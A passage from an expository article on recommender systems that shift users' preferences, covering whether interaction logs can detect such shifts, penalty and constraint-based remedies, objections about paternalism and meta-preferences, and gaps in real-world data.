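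### Whether logs can reveal a change in preferences

Suppose half of a site's readers click 10 percent of the outrage items they see, the other half click 60 percent, and these rates never change. The average click rate is 35 percent. Among readers who have just clicked an outrage item, the chance of clicking the next one is 53 percent, because most of them belong to the group with the higher rate. An analyst could conclude that clicking outrage increases the taste for it, although nobody's taste has changed. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, traces this problem to the economist James Heckman's 1981 work and points to models that address it by allowing for lasting differences between people.

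Even if earlier exposure causes later choices, preferences may not have changed. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) argues that people often need experience to discover what they value, so a taste that seems new may be an old one they had never had a chance to notice. Or the feed may have changed instead of the person, as when X users kept following accounts they had found through the algorithm. In a field experiment reported in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a platform temporarily showed people more of one kind of content. The recommender learned from their responses, so their feeds stayed different after the boost ended.

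*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li et al., 2026) proves that a related problem, telling a biased user from an unbiased one, cannot be solved using only data on users' actions. Suppose an article satisfies a reader 40 percent of the time, but the reader misremembers half of the disappointments as successes. The reader then perceives success 70 percent of the time (0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7), and behaves exactly like an unbiased reader whom the article actually satisfies 70 percent of the time.

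If the bias depends on what the person already believes, as confirmation bias does, an observer can detect it by making a favored option fail several times. A biased person will keep choosing the option after an unbiased person would have given up on it. Biechy and colleagues leave open whether passive observation could detect this kind of bias. Their theorem concerns fixed biases, not changing preferences, so it doesn't prove that Carroll and colleagues' task is impossible, but it does show that more data of the same kind may not help.

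Other results are more encouraging. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) points out that many systems choose content partly at random, which constantly creates small experiments. If platforms logged a little more about each interaction, they could use these experiments to estimate the effects of particular content features. *Debiased Model-based Interactive Recommendation* (2024) proves that, under strong assumptions, an analyst can recover each hidden component of a user's preferences up to an unknown transformation. That could reveal that a preference had changed but not by how much, and calculating the penalty requires both.

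Randomization can establish that showing people something changed their later choices. To conclude that those choices changed because people's preferences did, a platform still needs a defensible model of how preferences lead to choices, or it has to ask people about their preferences.

### Penalties that hold people in place

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object that some people welcome the changes a recommender causes. For example, someone might dislike mushrooms but want to enjoy them. Suppose this person currently scores mushroom recipes at −0.5 and would score them at 0.8 after a few good meals, but always scores pasta at 0.4. Under the equal-weight objective, a mushroom recipe would total 0.8 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.2 even after the person had come to love mushrooms, while pasta would total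 1.2. The recommender would therefore keep suggesting pasta, however much the person wanted to change.

The test results give this objection some support. Users of the penalized long-horizon recommender got 5.28 from the items they picked, while their original selves would have got 6.21 from the same items, so the recommender served users' original preferences better than their current ones. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues also acknowledge that relying on natural shifts means giving up on helping people improve more than they would have anyway.

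The penalty still lets a recommender change someone's preferences if the gain in engagement is large enough, and the 2022 paper explicitly rejects the goal of keeping preferences static. Leaving out the penalty is not neutral either, because training then gives no weight to even a complete change in someone's tastes. The charge of paternalism is harder to answer, since the developer picks the baseline and the weights without asking the user.

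Ashton and Franklin propose asking users about changes to their preferences. A recommender that could predict how an item would change someone might warn them first, much as film ratings warn viewers about content. Ashton and Franklin concede that a system could get around this by changing which preferences people want to have. Asking also requires an accurate forecast of the change, so it depends on the same estimates as the penalty.

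In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose replacing the penalty with two limits, one on how far a system may move someone's preferences from a baseline overall and one on how far it may move them in a single step. Changes within these limits would not be penalized. The baseline would depend on the setting, so a developer might compare a teaching system with a human tutor instead of with no teaching. They acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where existing preferences involve addiction or discrimination. They have not tested the proposal.

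### Real data

Carroll and colleagues tested their method only in simulation, although the only data it needs are the slates of items shown to users and the users' choices. Researchers have modeled changing preferences in real logs for other purposes. *Causal Disentangled Recommendation Against User Preference Shifts* (2023), for example, tracks readers whose interest in children's books drops sharply so that it can recommend better books, but it doesn't penalize a recommender for causing such changes. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) notes that many recommenders already learn how preferences develop, but that the effect of their recommendations on those preferences "remains unclear."

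Existing data sets often lack what the method needs. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) analyzes six months of logs from a news app whose users can edit their stated preferences. The app keeps only the current version of each profile, so nobody can reconstruct when the preferences changed. *Causal Collaborative Filtering* (2021) uses two public data sets, one from Yahoo and one from a coat-shopping study, that include feedback on randomly chosen items. Such feedback reflects current tastes with less distortion, but estimating a natural shift would require following people over time as they use a random feed.

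A platform could use the randomized comparison of recommenders proposed earlier to test the user model's forecasts. Before the comparison began, the platform would fit the model to old logs and predict how each group's choices from the shared test items would change. If the predictions were accurate, the platform could use the model to screen later recommenders.
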